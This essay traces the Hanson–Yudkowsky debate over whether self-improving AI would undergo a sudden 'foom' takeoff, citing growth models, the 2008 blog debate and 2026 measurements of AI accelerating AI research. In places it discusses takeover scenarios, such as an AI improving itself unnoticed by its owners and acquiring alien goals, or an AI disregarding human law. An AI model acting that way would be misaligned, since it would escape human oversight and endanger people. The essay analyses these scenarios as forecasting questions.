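Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, had been speaking about the singularity since the 1980s and published an essay on it in 1993. Hanson complained that many people saw big, fast change coming but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. He hoped to fix this by having everyone examine Vinge's version. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists the 34 people Hanson invited to comment, among them the physicist Freeman Dyson and the statistician I. J. Good. Thirteen sent comments, Vinge answered them, and on September 6 the discussion moved to the Extropians list.

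*Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) includes the programmer Hal Finney's defense of social science. People often said that we could no more understand superhuman minds than an insect can understand us. Finney replied that insects predict humans rather well in the few respects that matter to them. Butterflies flee from large animals, and lice and cockroaches do well among us. He thought that Hanson's reasoning from selection might be a similar kind of limited but useful knowledge. His examples have a selection effect, though, because they leave out the insects that humans have wiped out. Butterflies have also had millions of years to adapt to large animals, while nobody has had experience of superhuman minds.

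Vinge had suggested that machines able to run simulations faster than the brain would make progress look almost vertical to humans. Hanson took this to mean that faster processors bring faster progress, and saw two problems with this. Growth had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years, though the brain had not become any faster. Over the last century, computers had become vastly faster, but growth had hardly accelerated.

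Finney answered that computers still did too little of the world's thinking to matter, but might do most of it within a few decades. Hanson replied that if total computing power did determine how fast the economy grew, the economy might double every two years, and he wasn't sure that this was fast enough for Vinge. That would still be 41 percent growth a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

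On September 16 Vinge reduced his position to two claims. He argued that people could plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continued for another few years, and that the progress that followed would be qualitatively harder to understand than past advances. He thought a "very hard takeoff" was the most likely outcome, and that the second most likely was that people would never learn to manage such complex software. His definition of the singularity did not include the speed or form of the change.

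"O.K. Uncle," Hanson replied. He had assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to analyze, but now concluded that it meant little more than that big changes would come when superhumans arrived. Vinge had strong opinions about how soon and how fast this would happen, but wouldn't defend them.

This was a fair complaint, because Vinge's second claim doesn't specify what people will fail to understand. Damien Sullivan pointed out that supposedly no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, so companies already do things beyond any single mind. Economists can still predict a good deal about companies. Vinge expected a larger gap, like the one between a chimpanzee or a goldfish and a human. If he was right, companies are a poor guide, but he offered little evidence about the size of the gap.

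### Yudkowsky's seed AI

Max More wrote that he expected human-level AI but doubted that it would immediately lead to something drastically more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998) replied on September 7, in *Human AI to superhuman*, with an account of "seed AI", a program built to improve its own design repeatedly.

The program's progress would depend on its computing power, the efficiency of its code, and its intelligence. A more intelligent program can write more efficient code, which frees computing power for more intelligence. Yudkowsky called the level at which this cycle sustains itself the "Transcend Point". If a gain of one unit leads to a further gain of 0.9, then 0.81, and so on, the total approaches ten units. If each gain is at least as large as the one before, the total has no limit.

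Yudkowsky guessed that the AI would get stuck until it understood its own architecture, then jump from below human level to far above it. A less efficient first version could make a larger jump. If a crude AI needed a hundred times the computing power of a brain and then learned to run as efficiently as one, its old intelligence would take up only 1 percent of its hardware. He allowed that an AI might get stuck near human level, but for ten years at most.

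Hanson asked the next day what this rested on, if not a comparison with other ways that intelligence has grown. He drew three lessons from human history:

- People try the easiest big improvements first, which offsets their growing ability to make improvements.
- The whole world economy improves together, instead of one creature improving itself.
- Easy big wins are rare, and most growth comes from many small improvements.

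Why, then, should an isolated seed AI find a long series of easy big wins?

Yudkowsky answered that history offered no true comparison. Evolution had improved humans, which he described as B improving A, while a seed AI would be C improving C. He still drew comparisons with evolution, which he thought had gone in leaps, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, and with AI research, which he thought had consisted of a few big wins among many failures. His five examples were the speech program HEARSAY II, David Marr's theory of vision, neural networks, the analogy program Copycat, and EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program that used rules of thumb to improve its own rules of thumb.

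On September 10, Hanson (1998) proposed a test in *Singularity*. If AI had advanced through half a dozen big insights, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good at AI as an expert. Lenat himself had concluded from EURISKO that researchers had already found most of the big wins, and had gone on to build Cyc, a huge collection of small pieces of everyday knowledge.

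Yudkowsky wrote the page, with about a sentence on each of his five wins. He added that the main idea of general relativity also fits in two sentences but takes years to understand. In saying so he conceded part of Hanson's point, since people spend those years learning the smaller ideas that make the big one usable. About Cyc, he wrote "Lenat's wrong", because the project had missed its major goals. The later success of language models partly supports both men's views. Neural networks were on Yudkowsky's list, and they learned everyday knowledge without anyone entering it by hand, but they needed an enormous amount of text.

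They also disagreed about whether anything had ever improved itself. Hanson said that cultures do, because they choose what to teach the young. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had made people smarter and smarter people had made better cultures, but human intelligence had never redesigned itself. That distinction is real, but it doesn't show how fast an intelligence that redesigned itself would improve. Hanson noted that even the rise of the Cro-Magnons, if it was a breakthrough, had raised the growth rate but hadn't multiplied their numbers a hundredfold within a few years. He thought history allowed for faster growth in the future but gave little support to "AI gods in a few weeks".

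The same evening, John Clark, another member, asked what would happen if many small insights were necessary but machines found them astronomically faster. Hanson replied that he would first have to hear why the rate of discovery should rise so much. Clark also argued that an AI would change quickly because it could pass on acquired improvements directly, as cultures do. Hanson agreed that this suggested faster change, other things being equal, but said the dispute was about how fast, and whether other things were equal.

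### Four years to infinity

On September 18 Hanson asked for definitions. Machines already did arithmetic far faster than people, so "billions of times human intelligence" needed a measure, and he proposed the income a thinker could earn by solving real problems. He also said he could find no published, coherent analysis in favor of explosive growth, and that the closest thing was a passage in an essay on Yudkowsky's website.

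The passage starts from Moore's Law, which Yudkowsky stated as a doubling of computer speed every two years. Once computers as capable as human researchers do the work, they take two years to double their own speed. The next doubling takes them two years of their own time, but only one year on the calendar. The one after that takes six months. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

after which computing power is infinite.

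Hanson wasn't sure whether the doubling time was supposed to depend on all human thinking or only on the thinking that goes into computer hardware. If it depended on all thinking, the tripling of the population since 1930 should have greatly shortened it, but hadn't. If it depended only on hardware work, the growing number of hardware researchers should have had that effect. He didn't expect that doubling their number next year would halve the doubling time, and asked whether anyone had figures.

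Sullivan added that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He expected this to keep growth exponential and saw no reason for an explosion.

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the calculation only to introduce positive feedback. The real process would be faster, because it would include nanotechnology and better thinking as well as greater speed. He thought he could build an AI with superhuman scientific ability within five years, given computing power equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He wrote that he believed it would happen because he personally thought he could do it, which finally gave Hanson a forecast but no premises that anyone else could check.

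### Easy ideas first

They continued in a thread called "AI big wins". On September 24 Hanson translated Yudkowsky's account into symbols, with P for computing power, O for optimization (the speed and size of the code) and I for intelligence. An AI that works only on its intelligence raises it at a rate C(P, O, I), and similar functions A and B give the rates for the other two. Hanson then asked why a breakthrough was plausible and not merely possible.

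In *AI big wins*, Yudkowsky (1998) accepted the translation and argued that for any reasonable function f, the equation y′ = f(y) gives a curve that is either flat or sharp. This is incorrect, because a constant f(y) gives a straight line and f(y) = y gives ordinary exponential growth. The curve reaches infinity in a finite time only if f rises fast enough, as y² does.

Yudkowsky also suggested t′ = e^t for technology, in which t does reach infinity in a finite time. Hanson wrote the more general form t′ = a e^(b(t+c)) and pointed out that, depending on the constants, substantial growth could still take centuries. If t starts at zero, with b = 1 and c = 0, it reaches infinity after 1/a years, which is 200 years if a is 0.005 per year. Yudkowsky agreed that evening that his equation was as worthless as the Moore's Law argument, and asked Hanson to return to the feedback.

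Hanson replied that many systems have feedback without exploding. (Money earning compound interest is an example.) Yudkowsky had also argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI would invent nanotechnology and turn the planet into a computer. Hanson answered that this was a claim about eventual consequences, and that he was asking about rates.

Yudkowsky then argued, more convincingly, that because a computer program works at a very different speed from a person, it would be a remarkable coincidence if its self-improvement looked steady on a human timescale. It would probably finish within hours or be hopelessly slow. This argument is persuasive for a program working alone, but weaker if the program has to keep waiting for people to add hardware and ideas. Yudkowsky allowed that human programmers might hold the process to a human pace.

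Hanson answered with a simple model. An AI has a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which either fails or makes it 10 percent better. As it improves, it can test and carry out each idea more quickly. But it tries the most promising ideas first, so later successes take more searching and more work. Hanson asked why the AI's abilities should grow faster than the difficulty of improving it further.

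Neither man gave figures for the difficulty, but invented ones can illustrate how much depends on it. If the first improvement takes a month and each one speeds up the work by 10 percent, the AI is almost 14,000 times faster after 100 improvements.

| Each improvement is harder than the last by | Time for the 100th | Time for all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 7 hours | 22 months |
| 10 percent | 1 month | 8 years |
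| 15 percent | 7 years | 154 years |

The feedback is equally strong in every row. In the first, each improvement takes about 95 percent (1.05/1.10) as long as the one before, so even an unlimited number would fit into 22 months. In the last, each takes about 4.5 percent longer than the one before, so progress slows down.

Yudkowsky wrote on September 27, "Now that's the kind of argument I wanted to hear!" He accepted that an AI of fixed intelligence would run out of easy ideas, but thought the important question was whether it could reach the next level. He argued that human science moves fairly steadily because it includes people of very different abilities. A single AI would be more like a society in which every physicist was a Newton, until all of them became Einsteins. He also compared the AI to a climber whose arms grow longer with each rung of a ladder. The climber either goes all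 the way up or gets stuck until a human gives a boost.

Hanson answered that programmers also try the best changes to an AI's architecture first, so the same argument applied at that level. Yudkowsky said he meant the levels the AI reached by itself. He argued that each time the AI became more intelligent, it could write a new list of ideas, and this interaction between the AI and the list could produce explosive growth.

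By September 28 Hanson felt they were "going in circles". He wrote that people, too, think of new ideas as they learn, and that this has rarely made growth faster than exponential. He agreed that an explosion was possible and asked again for an argument that AI would be different.

In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published the kind of figures Hanson had requested for computer hardware. They estimated that keeping Moore's Law going took about 18 times as much research effort as it had in the early 1970s. The number of transistors on a chip had kept doubling about every two years, so Hanson was right that more researchers don't shorten the doubling time in proportion. But over some twenty doublings, an 18-fold increase means that each one took only about 15 percent more effort than the last. If computers did all of the research, worked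 twice as fast after every doubling and never had to wait for an experiment or a new factory, each doubling would take about 57 percent as long as the one before, and Yudkowsky's sum would come to a little under five years instead of four.

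## 2000 to 2026: The disagreement with Yudkowsky

Hanson always expected economic growth to speed up. He dated the first version of his forecast September 11, 1998, the day after he asked Yudkowsky for a page of AI's big insights. In his May 2000 revision, he projected that the world economy might come to double every two weeks. He and Yudkowsky later argued about who would control such growth.

### Hunting, farming and industry

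In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. The economic historian Brad De Long had built most of the series from population figures, because for most of history people lived near subsistence and output rose with population. Hanson saw a few long periods, or growth modes, in which the economy doubled at a roughly steady rate until a faster mode took over.

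He tried two models. One simply adds four exponential curves. The other, which he preferred, combines three and lets some transitions be sharper than others. If x is the output of the old mode and y the output of the new one, the total is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The switch is sudden when a is large and very gradual when a is near zero. The best fit for farming was 2.4, a sharp change, which makes sense if farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For industry it was 0.094, so gradual that the new mode would not overtake the old one until 2020.

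| Mode | Doubling time, four curves added | Doubling time, preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size, for comparison | 34 million years | 34 million years |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Early industry | 58 years | (no separate mode) |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | about 3 weeks to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

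In the preferred model, each mode doubled roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before, and the last row applies the same ratios to industry. In Hanson's example, a new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. He thought the cause might be computers that replace most human labor.

Three ratios are very little to extrapolate from, and one of them compares economic growth with the growth of animal brains. The two models fit the past almost equally well, but the slowest doubling time in the last row is about 160 times the fastest. The dates are even less reliable, because if industry multiplied output only as much as hunting or farming had, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson also tested the models on data up to 1900. His preferred model forecast a 22-fold rise in output over the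 twentieth century and the simpler one a 35-fold rise, while output actually rose 37-fold. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

A reader of Overcoming Bias, the blog Hanson started in 2006, objected that "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction, since most people would be dead before they could check it. The reader was more impressed by another of Hanson's papers, which modeled the effect of machine intelligence directly. In that model, growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent, and output doubles every 18 months, which is about forty times slower than doubling every two weeks.

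The growth paper is also relevant to the infinities discussed in the 1998 debate. A curve that accelerates smoothly to infinity fit the data much worse than either of Hanson's models and predicted infinite output in 2004. Such curves had a bad record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published one in *Science* that predicted an infinite human population on Friday, November 13, 2026.

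### Copies of people

Hanson had already described one way the economy could grow so fast. In *If Uploads Come First*, an article for *Extropy*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if engineers learned to copy a human brain into a computer before they understood how to design an AI. These copies, or uploads, would be quick and cheap to duplicate, so wages would fall while total wealth rose. Uploads who valued life even when it was short or hard would make more copies of themselves, and Darwinian selection would again shape human values.

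Hal Finney worried on the list in 1997 that competition would push uploads to run their minds unpleasantly fast. Hanson compared this to the arrival of farming. Farmers ate worse and worked harder than the herders before them, but farming could support far more people, and most of us descend from those who took it up.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes such a society in detail ("em" is short for emulation). He told Gizmodo that someone could train one em as a lawyer and make a billion copies, and that the em economy might double every month. In the book, most ems are copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people, and they work most of the time for little more than the cost of running them. Many firms and clans of copies compete, and no single project controls the society.

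Ems suited Hanson's view of intelligence. He saw a brain as an enormous store of accumulated detail, which people could copy without a master insight that a rival might lack. So far, though, AI programs do much of the work he assigned to ems, and nobody has emulated a human brain. His forecast from growth modes doesn't depend on which technology arrives first, but the book's picture of em society does.

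### The debate on Overcoming Bias

By 2008 Yudkowsky was writing for Hanson's blog, and in November and December they argued there about "foom", in which one AI project rises very quickly from modest ability to dominance. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which claims its tools are so good at improving tools that it can work in secret for years and then take over much of the world economy. He asked what evidence would persuade a reader to invest.

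Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who developed the computer mouse and an early hypertext system in the 1960s as part of a plan to build tools that would help people build better tools. The inventions were excellent, but everyone came to benefit from them, and Engelbart's laboratory never pulled ahead of others. Yudkowsky answered that the tools made engineers slightly more productive but did not redesign their brains, so the process never became a closed loop of self-improvement.

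The main dispute was over whether an AI project's gains would stay local. Hanson pointed out that no modern firm or country makes everything it uses. He argued that a project that traded parts and ideas with others would outgrow one that hid everything, and that rivals would copy much of what a project tried to hide. He also saw a trend in the earlier transitions, with leaders keeping less of the gain as information leaked more easily. The human lineage shared almost nothing with other apes, other people copied the first farmers to some extent, and industry spread from Britain within decades.

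Yudkowsky replied that parts of one artificial mind might be useless in another, and that an AI able to write its own improvements would have little reason to sell them. He thought the split between humans and other apes was the better comparison, because it involved a change in the brain itself. Hanson's trend has only three points, so it can't rule out Yudkowsky's comparison. But AI companies hire each other's staff, read the same papers and buy the same chips, which makes them much more like industrial firms than separate species.

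The argument about Lenat returned almost unchanged. Yudkowsky praised EURISKO and wrote that Lenat had then wasted his life on Cyc. Hanson again took Lenat's side in his post "I Heart Cyc". If a capable mind needs vast knowledge, an isolated project would have to collect most of it before it could take off. Yudkowsky thought a better architecture would learn that knowledge for itself, as a human child does and a chimpanzee cannot.

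They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson preferred concepts that economists had tested on many past innovations, and complained that Yudkowsky's "recursion" and "optimization" had not been tested this way. Yudkowsky thought past innovations were a misleading guide here, because human brains had stayed nearly the same throughout that history. In a post that revived his old Moore's Law argument, he imagined an Intel whose engineers run on Intel's own chips, and argued that a trend measured with human engineers would no longer apply.

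In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming or industry had. The audience favored Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. The motion defined their disagreement well, since both men accepted a future of extremely fast growth but disagreed about how large a share the first movers would control.

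### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky gave his most careful answer in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which addresses Hanson's 1998 question of why an AI's abilities should grow faster than the difficulty of improving it. Yudkowsky called the key quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment. If each improvement leads to another k times as large, his 1998 "Transcend Point" comes where k reaches one. He now compared this to the critical point of a nuclear chain reaction. Two projects whose values of k fall just on either side of one can therefore end very differently.

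Yudkowsky's main evidence came from human evolution. Our brains are roughly three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and large brains use a lot of energy and make childbirth dangerous. Natural selection would have stopped enlarging them if each increase had brought much less benefit than the last. Evolution enlarged them by blind trial and error over a few million years, without the brains helping to design their successors. Yudkowsky concluded that returns to better minds probably don't fall steeply in the range around human ability, and that a mind that could use its gains to improve itself further would do far better than evolution had.

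This argument is better than the ones Yudkowsky made in 1998 because it uses evidence about changing brains, not just about people with fixed ones. But it doesn't isolate the value of a better brain, because larger brains may have helped mainly by letting people learn from one another. In that case the gains came from accumulated culture, as Hanson would expect. Evidence that returns were good enough for evolution also doesn't give a value for k in a software project that needs chips and experiments too. Yudkowsky presented measuring these returns as an open problem.

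In October 2017 Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about the significance of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's new Go program. It started with only the rules, played itself for three days, and then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence against Hanson, since a fairly simple architecture had surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go without being given any of it. Hanson replied that computer science had always produced simple tools that do well on some tasks, and that one more was little evidence of how many tools a general intelligence needs.

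The result supports Yudkowsky on the narrow point about content. But Go, unlike most of the economy, has exact rules, a clear winner and a perfect simulator, so a program can generate all the experience it needs.

### Bets, and whose future it is

Hanson's UberTool question was an investor's question, consistent with the faith in betting odds he had shown since 1988. But neither his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky nor their 2011 debate ended in a bet between them. Yudkowsky did bet with Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason. In 2017 Caplan paid him $100 up front, and Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't wiped out humanity by 2030. Bets on extinction require paying the person who predicts it in advance, so they have the weakness of resembling loans. A bet on foom could avoid this problem by using an earlier sign, such as one company's share of AI revenue,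 but Hanson and Yudkowsky would have to agree that the sign came early enough to matter.

In 2023 Hanson proposed "foom liability" as another way to put a price on the danger of AI. A company whose AI caused harm would pay extra damages for each feature the accident shared with the foom scenario. Companies would have to buy insurance, which would give insurers a reason to estimate the danger. This could work for small accidents that give warning of larger ones, but not for a first accident that killed everyone, which is the case Yudkowsky fears.

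Their other long-running dispute is about values. Hanson had expected since 1994 that competition would change what our descendants want, and his colonization model took this to an extreme. He came to see AIs as descendants too. In a 2023 article for *Quillette* he called them our "mind children", made by us and trained on our writing, and argued that much of the fear of AI is fear of a future that would have grown strange even without AI. Yudkowsky had argued in "Value Is Fragile" (2009) that a mind missing even one part of human values could produce a worthless future. A mind that never got bored, for instance, might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

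This is partly an empirical question about how much AIs inherit from us. But we could accept AI descendants with odd opinions and still object to being killed by them. Hanson answers that law matters more than shared values. If AIs rely on property rights to deal with one another, humans who own property can live off it even when they can no longer compete. Yudkowsky expects an AI far stronger than everyone else to have no use for our laws. The dispute about values therefore depends partly on the one about foom, although many AIs of similar strength could also respect one another's property and still take ours.

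Yudkowsky has grown steadily more pessimistic. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls Yudkowsky's 2022 April Fool's Day post, which announced "death with dignity" as his institute's new strategy. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt. Asterisk's critical review, *More Was Possible*, finds that roughly the first two thirds of the book retell the story Yudkowsky and others were telling between 2005 and 2008, in which foom warps an AI's values beyond recognition. But the conclusion doesn't strictly need foom, because AIs that took ten years to overtake us could be just as dangerous if nobody had learned to control their goals.

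Hanson published his objections to that story before the book came out. In the *Quillette* article he argued that the story requires one system to improve enormously without its owners or rivals noticing, and to change from a useful tool into an agent with radically different goals. He thought each step unlikely. Since 2024 he has worried more that falling birth rates will shrink the population and stall innovation for a long time, before machines can take over the work.

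### The evidence in late 2026

Nobody in 1998 had measurements of an AI improving AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic looking for them. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

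This favors Yudkowsky, who said the feedback would be real and strong. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, the kind of limits Hanson had expected.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much help researchers must be getting from AI. Capability depends on computing power as well as algorithms, so if computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises the guess to about ten times.

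Hanson's 1998 model, in which an AI tries its best ideas first, gives a similar result. If Cotra is right, a tenfold increase in effective labor has only doubled the rate of progress, so other constraints cancel most of the gain. The doubled rate could still compound. Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, which would be far closer to Yudkowsky's timetable than to Hanson's.

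Data on particular research tasks are less dramatic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. The rapid rise favors Yudkowsky, but the uneven results fit Hanson's expectation that ability would consist of many separate skills.

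In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares such figures with forecasts based on benchmarks. The forecasts imply that AI can reliably complete tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as those Google observed. Real work evidently requires much that benchmarks leave out. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to remain the bottleneck because they will still have to do the parts of a job that nobody can specify as a task. He notes that the highest level of automation still stood at zero in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. This evidence supports Hanson for now, but it no longer would if AI learned to handle the parts of a job that can't be specified.

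Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Yudkowsky had always expected better design to do more than extra hardware. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic has to get its chips from other companies, so its progress still depends on the wider economy, as Hanson said it would.

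Hanson's best evidence is the current competition between AI companies. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest model matches Anthropic's on one broad index of capability and trails it by three points on another. No company has pulled far ahead, even though AI is speeding up research at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Yudkowsky can reply that the decisive stage hasn't begun. If research ran ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace, which might be enough to be decisive.

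Economic growth has not yet accelerated. The International Monetary Fund's October 2025 outlook put world growth at about 3 percent for 2025 and 2026, a doubling time of more than twenty years. Hanson's preferred model of 2000 implies nearly 6 percent for 2026, so it has overestimated growth in the industrial mode even before any new mode arrives. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that productivity tends to rise by steady amounts rather than steady percentages. If so, its percentage growth slows over time, which fits poorly with a theory of exponential modes, though Hanson's series measures total output, not productivity.

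However, slow growth today is weak evidence about the next transition. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode raises the growth rate by less than half a percent of its previous value in the year before it becomes noticeable. A growth rate of 3 percent would rise to about 3.01 percent, a change too small for any statistical office to detect.
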